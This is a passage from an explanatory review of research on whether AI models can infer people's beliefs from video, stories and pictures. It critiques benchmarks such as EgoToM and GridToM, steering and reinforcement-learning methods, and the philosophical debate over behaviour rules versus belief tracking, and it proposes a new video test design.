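Both scores rose, so the heads seem to affect how the model uses the information about the door. If the push had only made the model favour one room, one score would have risen and the other fallen. Pushing towards the all-seeing observer's view helped less, as Li and colleagues had expected.

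The large gains in the last column are partly misleading. With video only, steered LLaVA-NeXT-Video got both versions right in 16.4% of scenes, but it also got both wrong in 10.8%, up from 1.4%. Much of the gain came from the model changing its answer between the two versions more often, whether correctly or incorrectly. The improvement with video and text is more convincing, with both answers right in 22.0% of scenes and both wrong in 6.6%. However, 22.0% is still below the 25% expected from coin flips.

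Qwen2-VL's published scores in the three columns cannot all be correct if they describe the same run. A model that got 60.4% of the true-belief versions and 97.4% of the false-belief versions right must have got both right in at least 57.8% of scenes, but the published figure is 31.2%. Li and colleagues may have chosen the strength of the push separately for each column.

### Newer models and the record of who saw what

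Models have improved since the GridToM tests, but some of the newest results lack the true-belief control that revealed GPT-4o's weakness. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave nearly 100% probability to the container where a mistaken character would look, in both text and pictures, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were much less reliable. But the character was mistaken in every condition, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-5 would also recognise a true belief.

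*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) separates the steps that GridToM combines. In its household narratives, a model has to report the state of the world, who had access to which information, and what each person believes. Claude Opus 5.5 got 99.0% of the facts about the world right, but only 75.8% of the access records and 71.2% of the beliefs. Given the access records, it got 92.3% of the beliefs right, so it had mostly struggled to track who had learned what. It got 35.7% of beliefs wrong when they should have stayed the same because the person received no new evidence, compared with 7.6% when they should have changed.

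Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 99.4% right on all three steps. When it had to choose an action that depended on someone's belief, it chose correctly 86.2% of the time. This rose to 100% when the researchers stated the beliefs for it. So the model did not always use people's beliefs to decide what to do, even though it could report them almost without error.

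## How well do current models infer beliefs in everyday video?

The main test of belief inference in everyday video is EgoToM, which consists of multiple-choice questions about first-person recordings of activities such as sewing or mowing a lawn. The newest models with published scores choose the belief marked as correct about half the time, compared with about 70% for people and 25% for random guessing. These scores are hard to interpret because the test conditions differed for people and models, and a language model wrote the correct answers. In the simulated scenes, programmers determined what each agent believed by deciding what it could see, but nobody has that control over everyday video.

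### Beliefs written with hindsight

Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025), in *EgoToM*, started with five-minute clips from Ego4D, a large collection of video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. (This is a different Li from the one who led the work on GridToM.) Ego4D's narrators had already described the wearers' actions line by line. GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, turned these descriptions into questions in two stages:

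1. **Correct answers.** GPT-4-Turbo read the narration of the whole clip and chose a moment in the second half when the wearer moves on to something new. It then wrote down the wearer's goal, the next three actions, and the belief that led to those actions.
2. **Wrong answers.** GPT-4-Turbo read the narration only up to that moment, along with the correct answers, and wrote plausible alternatives. Each wrong belief came with the actions that would follow from it.

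In one example from the instructions, someone picks up scissors, trims a thread and passes it through a needle, and the belief given is that the thread is too thick for the needle's eye. But the person might have done the same because they thought the thread was frayed or too long. Nobody asked the camera wearers what they believed, so each label is an explanation that fits their later actions, written by a model that had not seen the video. Fan and colleagues could check SoMi-ToM's first-person answers against the game's record, but these videos have no such record.

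The EgoToM researchers watched the clips and kept only questions whose correct answer seemed accurate and possible to infer from the video up to that point. Their rules allowed a slightly inaccurate answer if the alternatives were clearly worse. They acknowledge that a camera wearer can have several beliefs at once, so marking one as true and the others as false is sometimes too rigid. They suggest also comparing models' choices with the whole range of answers people give.

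A model can often choose the best explanation for a camera wearer's actions without separating what the wearer believes from what is true. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to give beliefs about the state of objects or the progress of the task. In one label, the wearer believes that a computer under assembly needs more components. A model that sees an unfinished computer can choose this answer without considering what the wearer knows. EgoToM has no separate score for false beliefs and no true-belief controls. Choosing the best explanation is still a useful ability, especially for an assistant in smart glasses.

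The viewpoint also limits what EgoToM tests. The camera shows the wearer's hands and roughly what is in front of the wearer, but not their face or posture, so a model has to rely on actions and surroundings.

### Questions that models could answer without the video

Li and colleagues wanted to remove questions that a model could answer from the wording alone. They had GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answer each question three times without video or narration, with the options shuffled each time. They dropped any question that either model got right all three times.

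About 6,400 clips went into this filtering step, and about 1,200 belief questions remained. If each clip supplied one belief question, the two models could guess about four-fifths of the answers without any information about the clip. Random guessing would have removed only about 3% of the questions. One possible reason for the gap is that GPT-4-Turbo was told to describe what happened when writing the correct answers, but to be "creative but plausible" when writing the wrong ones.

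After the researchers' own check, EgoToM had 351 goal questions with three options each, plus 334 belief questions and 354 action questions with four options each. The table shows the percentage of belief questions answered correctly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated these percentages in *Video-Only ToM* from the charts in the original EgoToM paper. "Last moment" means the final frame or the final line of narration.

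| System | Question only | Last moment | Last 5 seconds | Last 30 seconds | Whole clip so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, video | | | 71 | 72 | |
| GPT-4-Turbo, video | 18 | 50 | 51 | 53 | 45 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, narration | 18 | 34 | 44 | 48 | 47 |
| VideoLLaMA2-72B, video | 30 | 54 | 50 | 48 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, narration | 30 | 40 | 45 | 46 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narration | 36 | 39 | 41 | 42 | 40 |

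GPT-4-Turbo scores below chance on the question alone because the filter removed the questions that it consistently guessed right. This also puts it at a disadvantage when it has the video, because if the video doesn't settle the answer and it falls back on its first guess, that guess is now usually wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that wasn't used in the filtering, scores 36% on the question alone. Adding the narration raises its score only to 40%, so most of that score is not evidence that it understood what happened in the clip.

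The filter may also widen the gap between models and people, because it keeps questions whose wording misleads language models but does not select for questions that mislead people. However, VideoLLaMA2-72B was not used for filtering either, and its best score was only 54%. Reporting every model's score both with and without the video, as in the table, makes the comparison fairer.

### What people gain from watching longer

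The human score comes from four of the researchers' colleagues, who knew nothing about the project. They answered 225 questions of all three types, watching the videos at 1.5 times normal speed. If a third of the questions were about beliefs, the human score on beliefs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap between people and most of the 2025 models. But when people disagreed with the label, the score does not show whether they or GPT-4-Turbo had misread the wearer.

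People scored almost the same on belief questions after watching 30 seconds of video as after watching five seconds. This is surprising for a test of belief, since a person's beliefs depend on what they have seen and done. Some questions require the earlier video. In one, a person mowing a lawn has already checked the oil tank, so they are unlikely to think the oil is low. The results suggest that such questions are rare, or at least that the extra 25 seconds seldom contain the evidence needed to answer them.

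Li and colleagues suggest that people may be quick at this kind of inference. The researchers noticed that the longer videos sometimes led people to abandon a correct answer. They also found that the last frames sometimes show the start of the next action, because Ego4D's timestamps are imprecise. A viewer who sees a hand reaching for the scissors can infer the belief that explains cutting something from that behaviour, without keeping track of what the wearer has learned.

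Models did worse with the whole clip than with the last 30 seconds, but this may be due to how they received the video. GPT-4-Turbo always got 20 frames, which is four a second for a five-second clip but only one every 12 seconds for a four-minute clip. A model given the whole clip therefore gets far fewer frames from the final moments, on which the answer usually depends.

### Scores of newer models

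The next table gives belief scores from two later studies. Liu and colleagues gave models 24 frames from the whole clip. *Reality vs Counterfactual* (Hou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 32 frames from 30-second videos and appears to include only 50 belief questions.

| Model | Video | Belief score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole clip | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Whole clip | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Whole clip | 51.3 |
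| Qwen3-VL-235B | Whole clip | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Whole clip | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 seconds | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three versions | 30 seconds | 62.0 to 66.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, scored 20 points higher in the second study than in the first. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference, but it still strongly suggests that the whole-clip scores underestimate what models can do. GPT-4o's below-chance score also suggests a problem with the test rather than a complete inability to infer beliefs. For example, GPT-4o might have refused to answer some questions or made the same misleading first guesses as GPT-4-Turbo.

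Hou and colleagues give a human score of 78% and credit it to the original paper, but the figure in that paper is about 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore between 4 and 16 points behind people, and with 50 questions the uncertainty is almost as large as the gap. The newest models in these comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3-VL-235B, are not among the strongest of late 2026, so the gap of about 20 points from 2025 does not establish a limit for current systems.

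### Steering a model towards the correct answers

Liu and colleagues also tried to raise the scores by changing models' internal activity, with a method called VisionToM. It extends the steering of attention heads that Li and colleagues used on GridToM. VisionToM works out two directions in which to push the heads' outputs:

- **The visual direction.** The researchers make tiny changes to the pixels, calculated to cause wrong answers. They then compare the heads' outputs for the original and altered frames. The average difference should point towards making better use of the picture.
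- **The answer direction.** They keep the video the same and compare the heads' outputs for correct and wrong answers. They sort the wrong answers into clusters, and a small network for each cluster learns how to move the outputs towards those for the correct answer.

VisionToM adds both directions to the outputs of the most sensitive heads while the model answers a new question. The researchers learned the directions from 30% of EgoToM's questions and tested them on the other 70%, which includes about 234 belief questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those belief questions.

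| Model | No steering | Visual direction only | Answer direction only | Both | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 38.9 | 39.2 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 35.6 | 40.6 | 42.0 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6 | 45.3 | 50.9 | 59.8 | 35.5 |

With steering, the large Qwen model gained 16.2 points, about 38 questions, and overtook the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested without steering. Steering along random directions made almost no difference, so the gain depends on which directions are used.

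For the two smaller models, nearly all the improvement on beliefs comes from the answer direction. In EgoToM, GPT-4-Turbo wrote every correct belief knowing what happened next, and wrote the wrong ones as alternatives. The answer direction might therefore capture a difference in wording between correct and wrong answers, rather than a better understanding of the wearer. Steering the models on questions paired with the wrong video would help separate these explanations. If the score still rose by six points, the improvement would have come from the wording.

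Some evidence goes against the wording explanation. When Liu and colleagues applied the directions learned on EgoToM to MMToM-QA, the household test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's belief score from video alone rose from 47.0% to 64.3%, even though the questions there have a different style. However, a model can answer those questions without tracking what anyone has seen.

### Rewarding models for using the order of events

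Hou and colleagues trained a model instead of steering it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. For each question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a group of answers. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. An answer earns 1 point for the right format, 1 point for being correct, and 0.1 more if it is correct and of a suitable length.

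The researchers' addition is a contrastive reward. The model also answers the same question with the frames in random order, which they call a counterfactual world. If p is the share of correct answers with the frames in order and q the share with them shuffled, every correct answer to the ordered video earns a bonus of 0.3 when:

p > 0.8 × q

The aim is to teach the model to infer beliefs from how events unfold. The term "counterfactual" is loose, however, because shuffling the frames does not create a situation in which the person would have believed something else. The rule also does not require the model to do better when the frames are in order. A model that gets half its answers right in both conditions earns the bonus, since 0.5 is greater than 0.4.

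Another problem is that, by the published formulas, the bonus can affect training only when the answers in a group differ in format or length as well as correctness. Suppose a group has eight answers, all of suitable format and length, and four are correct. Without the bonus, correct answers earn 2.1 and wrong ones 1, so their advantages are +1 and −1. With the bonus, correct answers earn 2.4, but the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation, which is also larger, so the advantages stay the same.

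The table gives the belief results, with the number of questions calculated from the published percentages. Hou and colleagues used EgoTaskQA, another set of questions about first-person video, to test whether the training carried over.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EgoToM beliefs | EgoTaskQA beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% (28 of 50) | 53.3% (16 of 30) |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74% (37 of 50) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |
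| With the contrastive reward | 82% (41 of 50) | 66.7% (20 of 30) |

Training with the contrastive reward gave four more correct answers on EgoToM and one more on EgoTaskQA than ordinary training. With other settings of the reward, the EgoToM score ranged from 76% to 80%, which is one to three more correct answers than ordinary training. These differences are too small to show that the reward works.

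Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a much larger gain, but it may have taught the model how GPT-4-Turbo writes correct answers. The model trained on 872 EgoToM questions written in the same way as the test questions. After training, it agreed with the labels on 98% of the goal questions, compared with 90% for people. Its average score rose by 28 points across the three types of EgoToM question, but by less than one point across the four types of EgoTaskQA question. The gain on belief questions carried over to EgoTaskQA better than the other gains, but it amounts to three questions. Training another copy with the video blanked out would show how much the model can learn from the wording alone.

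### Short films and social clips

EgoToM mostly shows people busy with objects, while the questions in *MOMENTS* (also written MoMentS) are about people dealing with each other. For this benchmark, Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 16 annotators write 2,335 questions about 168 short films. Each question has four options and is about the end of a scene. The annotators watched each whole film first, so they sometimes knew more about a character than a viewer would at that point.

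The questions cover seven abilities: understanding beliefs, knowledge, perception, desires, intentions, emotions and non-literal speech such as sarcasm. The belief questions cover more than the location of objects. One asks what a woman thinks of a man who is watching television, and the answer is that she finds him aggressive. Some questions in the other categories are closer to a false-belief test. One asks why a woman did not protect herself from a man. The answer is that he came from behind and she did not see him.

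People averaged 86.3% across all the questions. The best model in the main comparison, LLaVA-Video-72B, got 67.7% with the video and a transcript of the relevant scene, and 62.1% with the transcript alone, so the video added only 5.6 points. These averages combine all seven abilities, so they do not show how well the model inferred beliefs.

Prompting can improve the results. *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) describes prompts that have a model reason about what it perceives, then the situation, and then the social norms that apply. These prompts raised the MoMentS scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0 points and the newer Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6.5, again over all types of question.

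*WildToM* (2026), which is still a draft, uses 290 clips of social interactions, including some from the earlier Social-IQ dataset. Of its 889 questions, 224 are about beliefs, and more than half of the 889 require second-order reasoning. Its own system scored 72.7% overall, compared with 62.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the other models. Second-order questions were only slightly harder than first-order ones for beliefs and desires, but much harder for intentions and knowledge. *WildToM* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 but does not specify whether this measures agreement on the answers or on how to categorise the questions.

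Among other new benchmarks, *LF-VideoQA* (2026) has long-form theory-of-mind questions about long videos, and *AffToM* (2026) covers what people in a group infer about each other's emotions.

### Body language

*Mind the Motions* tests the ability to read body language, which might help with inferring beliefs, but its labels are emotions, attitudes and intentions. The researchers cut four-second clips from sitcoms, films and reality shows, and marked cues such as crossed arms or a touch of the neck. They interpreted these using Joe Navarro's dictionary of body language, which links crossed arms to feeling insecure or threatened. Annotators chose the meaning that best fitted the scene, or labelled the cue "invalid" if it did not indicate a particular mental state.

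Models had to use the clip and up to a minute of dialogue to choose the meaning of a cue. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Cues with a meaning | "Invalid" cues |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 76.3 | 86.3 |
| Other people | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-o1 | 64.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.5 | 30.0 |

Both models matched non-experts when a cue had a meaning, but they often assigned meaning to cues where the annotators saw none. For example, GPT-o1 interpreted someone merely sitting forward as wanting to show empathy. A system that does this could be risky in practice, since most everyday movements reveal little about what someone thinks.

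GPT-o1 also chose the next line of dialogue correctly 95.7% of the time, more often than the psychologists (90.0%). But it correctly judged whether a given cue appeared in a clip only 45.0% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the psychologists, so it may have predicted the dialogue mainly from the transcript. The cue-detection scores need a better baseline, because a very small model scored 95.6%, probably by almost always answering that the cue appears.

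These results come from models that are now old, and agreement with one dictionary is a limited standard. Nobody asked the people in the clips what they felt, and many of them were acting.

### Illustrated stories and newer models

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in this group of studies. It uses illustrated stories instead of video, modelled on a set of tasks that psychologists use with children. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the stories and a related model drew the pictures, which people then checked and corrected. A model must answer in its own words, and it gets credit for a story only if all its answers for that story are right.

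In 399 of the 591 stories, the text contains everything needed to answer. On the belief stories in this group, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 98.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 96.2%, compared with 84.4% for people. Both models scored the same without the pictures, and even GPT-4o scored 98.1% with them. Current models can therefore answer ordinary belief questions about a written story well, but these scores do not show whether they could infer the same beliefs from a recording.

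Second-order stories are harder. In one, a boy asks his mother for a toy car, then shouts that he wants a robot instead, but she does not hear. The cars are sold out, so she buys the robot and apologises that the shop did not have what he asked for. The boy is surprised when he opens the bag, because he thought she knew he wanted the robot. Models often wrongly said he was surprised because he believed she did not know he had changed his mind. With pictures, GPT-5.4 got 57.1% of these stories right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 28.6%. People got 25.0%, but that figure may come from as few as eight attempts.

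The other 192 stories require information from the pictures. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.5% on them and people scored 52.0%, but there is no separate score for beliefs. The most relevant story tests whether a model can work out what someone sees. A girl asks her father for the big cookie. The kitchen has three cookies, but he can see only the small and medium ones from where he stands, so he will think the medium one is the big one.

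Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered that he would pack the largest cookie. When told that he had packed the medium one and asked why, they suggested that the largest was too big for a snack. This explanation fits his action but gets his belief wrong. GPT-4-Turbo could have made the same kind of mistake when it wrote EgoToM's labels, since it also had to explain people's actions after the fact.

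## When does a right answer show that a system has inferred a mental state?

Suppose a system watches the teddy bear scene and predicts that the owner will go to the desk when he returns, although the bear is now in the bag. The system may have worked out that he still believes the bear is at the desk, or it may have learned a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. True-belief controls don't distinguish between these explanations, because the rule gives the right answer in those cases too. Psychologists who study animals and infants have argued about this problem for decades.

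### The argument from behaviour rules

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees sort behaviour into abstract categories, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what others will do next. They doubt that experiments have shown anything more. In one experiment, a subordinate chimpanzee went for hidden food more often when a dominant one had not watched an experimenter hide it. The subordinate might have reasoned that its rival didn't know where the food was, but it might equally have relied on the fact that a rival who faces food as it is being hidden usually goes after it.

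The experimenters added a control in which a different dominant animal appeared after the hiding. Povinelli and Vonk replied that the rule also covers this case, since the newcomer had never faced the food. They think more controls of this kind cannot settle the matter. Anyone who attributes a mental state must infer it from something observable, and a rule can use the same observation directly.

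Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, sets out the argument in steps. For the teddy bear video, they are:

1. A system can infer what the owner believes only from observable facts, such as when he left, which way he faced and where the bear was at the time.
2. A rule can use the same facts without mentioning belief. For example, people go to the place where an object was when they last faced it with nothing in the way.
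3. We should not credit a system with reasoning about minds when a simpler explanation will do.
4. The right answer therefore shows only that the system can read behaviour.

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman raised a similar objection in 2005 to experiments that seemed to show infants understanding false beliefs. *Submentalizing* (Heyes, 2014) extended it to adults. Submentalising is Heyes's term for general-purpose processes, such as shifts of attention, whose effects look like thinking about minds. In one experiment, people saw a human figure facing one wall of a room and had to confirm how many dots they themselves could see. They answered more slowly when some of the dots were behind the figure, as if they automatically registered what it saw. But an arrow, which cannot see anything, slowed them by a similar amount when it replaced the figure.

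A video model could use a person's gaze in the same way, by treating the objects on one side of the room as more likely answers. Researchers could check this by replacing the person with a lamp that points in the same direction and seeing whether the predicted belief still changes. Borg points out that the arrow result is limited because nobody in the experiment was trying to predict what the figure would do. People might still think about minds when they have an action to predict.

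### Replies to the argument

Step 3 assumes that rules are simpler than beliefs, which becomes doubtful as the number of situations grows. Suppose a woman could learn where a key is in five ways, such as seeing it or hearing about it from a friend, and that this could affect five kinds of action, such as fetching the key or hiding it from someone else. Connecting each source directly to each action would take 25 rules. A system that tracks her belief about the key's location needs only ten, five from the sources to the belief and five from the belief to the actions. Borg makes the general point about human observers, and Call and Tomasello made it about chimpanzees, which had succeeded in many experiments that presented new problems.

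This reply shows that success across many unfamiliar combinations is better evidence than success on one kind of test. The reply is less convincing for a neural network with billions of parameters, which can store 25 rules about as easily as ten. Povinelli and Vonk also argue that an animal needs the behavioural categories anyway, because it has to recognise that a rival faced the food before it can infer what the rival knows. Inferring beliefs would then add to the rules rather than replace them.

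A more radical reply is that there may be nothing to find beyond the right answers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a believer, an approach he called the intentional stance. By the same reasoning, a system that answers correctly about enough new people and situations has the ability to infer beliefs, however it works inside. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) take a similar view of machines. They note that a system might rely on something that always accompanies the belief instead of the belief itself, and say this makes no practical difference if the predictions are right.

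That is a reasonable standard for a household robot, but "always" is a strong condition. In most recordings, people believe an object is where it really is, so a system can usually answer correctly by tracking the object instead of the belief. This substitute fails when someone doesn't see the object being moved. Judging a system by its behaviour is therefore fair only if the tests include enough cases where such a substitute and the belief give different answers.

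People also use simple rules. A tennis player may guess where a serve will go from tiny movements without being aware of them, and a customer can buy meat with hardly a thought about the butcher's beliefs. So if a system used a rule on one question, that does not show that it cannot infer beliefs on another. But this argument does not excuse a system that has only rules, because people can also reason about minds when a familiar rule fails. Borg gives the example of a man who fills a glass of water after exercising. An onlooker would expect him to drink it, but a friend who watched a programme with him about the benefits of sugared water would expect him to carry it to the sugar.

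Borg also argues that people could not learn the right rules without attributing mental states. If a hungry man leaves his food, an observer has to consider whether he dislikes it before drawing a conclusion about hungry people. This is a good argument about people, but it may not apply to trained networks. In TBD, the annotators had already made such judgements when they labelled the videos, so a network could learn rules from the labels that it could not have learned without them.

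### What does it mean to have a theory of mind?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about language models to what researchers mean when they say that a model "has" theory of mind. They distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- The model gives the same answers as people.
- It reaches them by the same kind of computation.
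- That computation uses a theory of how mental states cause actions, and works backward from the actions.

Most of the evidence in favour of language models supports the claim that they give the answers people give, while most of the evidence against them concerns whether they compute those answers the way people do, so both can be right. Hu and colleagues think researchers should test the computation. They compare the problem to multiplication, where a program that stores the answer to every question it has failed will score higher and higher without learning to multiply.

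One way to test whether a model has more than stored answers is to change the situation but keep the principle. Hu and colleagues recommend a benchmark called AGENT, in which a model can learn from scenes where someone saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit. The test scenes might instead show a barrier with a hole in it. A model should pass if it has learned that people avoid unnecessary effort, but not if it has learned only about bridges.

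Cuzzolin argues that researchers have been building partial models of theory of mind without rigorously defining it, and proposes principles for a definition. The first is that a machine theory of mind should keep learning from experience. The second is that, when it has no evidence about someone, it should simulate their thinking using its own. Cuzzolin also expects such a system to explain why people act as they do and to help with rare situations, where past behaviour is a poor guide.

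Testing these principles is harder than checking a single answer. Most video benchmarks cannot test the first, because a short clip of a stranger gives a model no chance to revise its view of that person. ToMnet came closer because it used an agent's past episodes to predict the agent's behavior in the next one. The second principle carries the risk that a system will assume other people think as it does, so it needs a way to detect when they don't. Premack and Woodruff noticed this risk with the chimpanzee Sarah, who might have chosen what she would have done herself.

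### Stories with one detail changed

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to two false-belief tests that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, had passed. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Each change should have reversed the answer, or at least removed the reason for it. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the original answer.

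| Story | Original answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot see into the bag and reads the label | Chocolate (correct) | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| John comes back without knowing that Mark moved the cat | Basket (correct) | 98% |
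| The containers are transparent, with a glass chest as the first | Chest | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | Basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

Despite its failures, GPT-3.5 correctly completed a sentence about what Sam loves eating with "popcorn" in the transparent-bag story, but an accidental extra space in the story changed its answer to "chocolate". Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a program answers a hundred easy multiplication problems but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy ones.

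These results come from older models, and the evidence on later ones is mixed. According to the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 reached human level on a set of standard false-belief tasks, but large models that passed the second-order Sally-Anne test sometimes failed reworded versions. On GridToM's open-door stories, which closely resemble Ullman's transparent-bag task, models given only the text ranged from always wrong to always right. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 still often made errors about beliefs that should have stayed the same.

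Answering Ullman's own stories correctly would now be weak evidence that a model infers mental states, because the stories have been public since 2023. Hu and colleagues warn that companies can keep updating a model on the examples it fails, which raises its scores without necessarily changing how it reasons. They suggest testing models that anyone can download, since those stay fixed.

A system that fails an altered story may still be able to infer mental states. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories, though the models did even worse. To follow the transparent-bag story, a reader has to understand that Sam can see through the bag, as well as work out what she thinks. Written stories can also give unintended hints. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, readers may assume that this matters and that she can rely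 only on the label. Video avoids this problem because viewers would see a closed bag without having their attention drawn to smell or taste.

A model can also answer a question correctly while being wrong about other beliefs in the story. In an example from *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), Bob leaves before Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket. A model might correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but get wrong what Bob believes Alice believes. The researchers therefore had models list every relevant belief in 895 stories. The best model's lists matched the reference lists with an F1 score of 61.6%. When models were given the beliefs and only had to classify them, for example as true or false, the best scored 86.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after the researchers had compared its work with human annotations of 21 other stories, so some mismatches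 may be due to errors in the reference lists.

### A video test that separates beliefs from rules

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different kind of experiment. A chimpanzee would first try on a red bucket that she could not see through and a blue one that she could. She would then beg for food from people wearing the buckets. Since she would never have watched anyone behave with either bucket on, she would have no rule about how the wearers behave. If she preferred the person in the blue bucket, Povinelli and Vonk would take it as strong evidence that she understood who could see her.

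*A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes a similar study with infants. One group of 18-month-olds wore opaque blindfolds, and another wore see-through blindfolds that looked identical. Both groups then watched an adult put on a blindfold while a puppet removed a hidden object. Only the infants who had worn the opaque kind expected the adult to act on a false belief. Both groups saw the same scene, so the difference must have come from what they had learned about the blindfold.

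A test for video models could borrow this method. It should pair every false belief with a true one and use cues whose meaning the model cannot have learned beforehand. It should change what a person can see while the objects stay the same. It also needs cases in which someone deliberately avoids the place where she thinks an object is. Here is one possible version:

1. The video opens with the view through two pairs of goggles. The pair with the red frame blocks everything, and the pair with the blue frame is clear. From the outside, the lenses look the same.
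2. A woman puts a key in a tin. She sits facing the tin and a wooden box, then puts on headphones and one of the pairs of goggles.
3. A man moves the key from the tin to the box, closes both lids and leaves.
4. She takes off the goggles and headphones. A card tells her either to fetch the key or to put her phone in the container without the key. The video stops there, and the model has to say which container she will open first.

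The table shows how five strategies would answer. An object guesser names the container that holds the key. A rule follower names the place where the key was when the woman last faced it with her eyes uncovered. A goal reader understands the card but assumes she knows where the key is.

| Strategy | Fetch the key, red goggles | Fetch the key, blue goggles | Avoid the key, red goggles | Avoid the key, blue goggles | Correct |
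|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object guesser | Box | Box | Box | Box | 2 of 4 |
| Rule follower | Tin | Tin | Tin | Tin | 2 of 4 |
| Goal reader | Box | Box | Tin | Tin | 2 of 4 |
| Rule follower who also reads the card | Tin | Tin | Box | Box | 2 of 4 |
| Belief tracker | Tin | Box | Box | Tin | 4 of 4 |

When the woman wears the red goggles, she thinks the key is still in the tin. She opens the tin if she wants the key, and the box if she wants the container without it. With the blue goggles, she saw the man move the key, so both answers are reversed. The four simpler strategies each score 50%, so researchers should give credit only when all four answers are correct. Random guessing would get all four right about 6% of the time.

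Because the video stops before the woman moves, researchers could film the scene once and change only the colour of the frame and the words on the card. In half of the sets, the blue pair should be the opaque one, so that a model cannot learn to associate a colour with an answer. Researchers should also ask the model where the key is, what the card says and whether anyone could see through the goggles. A model that gets these questions wrong has misread the video, and its answer about the woman reveals little about how it handles beliefs. People should take the same test, since some may find it confusing.

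A sceptic could still attribute a perfect score to a learned rule that treats someone's eyes as uncovered whenever the camera can see through what she is wearing. Unlike the chimpanzee with the buckets, a large model has probably encountered many descriptions of people in blindfolds and sunglasses, so it could have learned the rule from them. The researchers could test this with a version in which a friend tells the woman through the headphones that the key has moved. The rule about eyes would fail, but a model that tracks beliefs would only have to update where the woman thinks the key is. Each new way for the woman to learn about the key makes a list of separate rules a less plausible explanation for a model's success.

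### Reporting a belief and acting on it

In all of these tests, the system has to give an answer, but an assistant also has to act. If the woman wore the opaque goggles and wants the key, a helpful assistant would tell her that it has moved. If she could see, she doesn't need to be told. Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this difference as a gap between knowing and doing.

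Riemer and colleagues demonstrated the gap with rock, paper, scissors. A language model played 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. They measured regret, the number of points a player gave up compared with the best possible play:

regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − reward received)

Random play scores 0 on average, while the best reply scores 1 point a round, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. The table compares two language models with a simple program that counts the opponent's past moves.

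| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

Llama-2 could predict the next move almost perfectly but played little better than at random. The models tested are old, and the game hardly requires a theory of mind, since counting moves is enough to win. But the experiment shows that a model can correctly predict someone's behaviour without using the prediction to decide what to do next. People usually act on what they know about others, so psychologists can often assume that a person who predicts correctly will also use the prediction.

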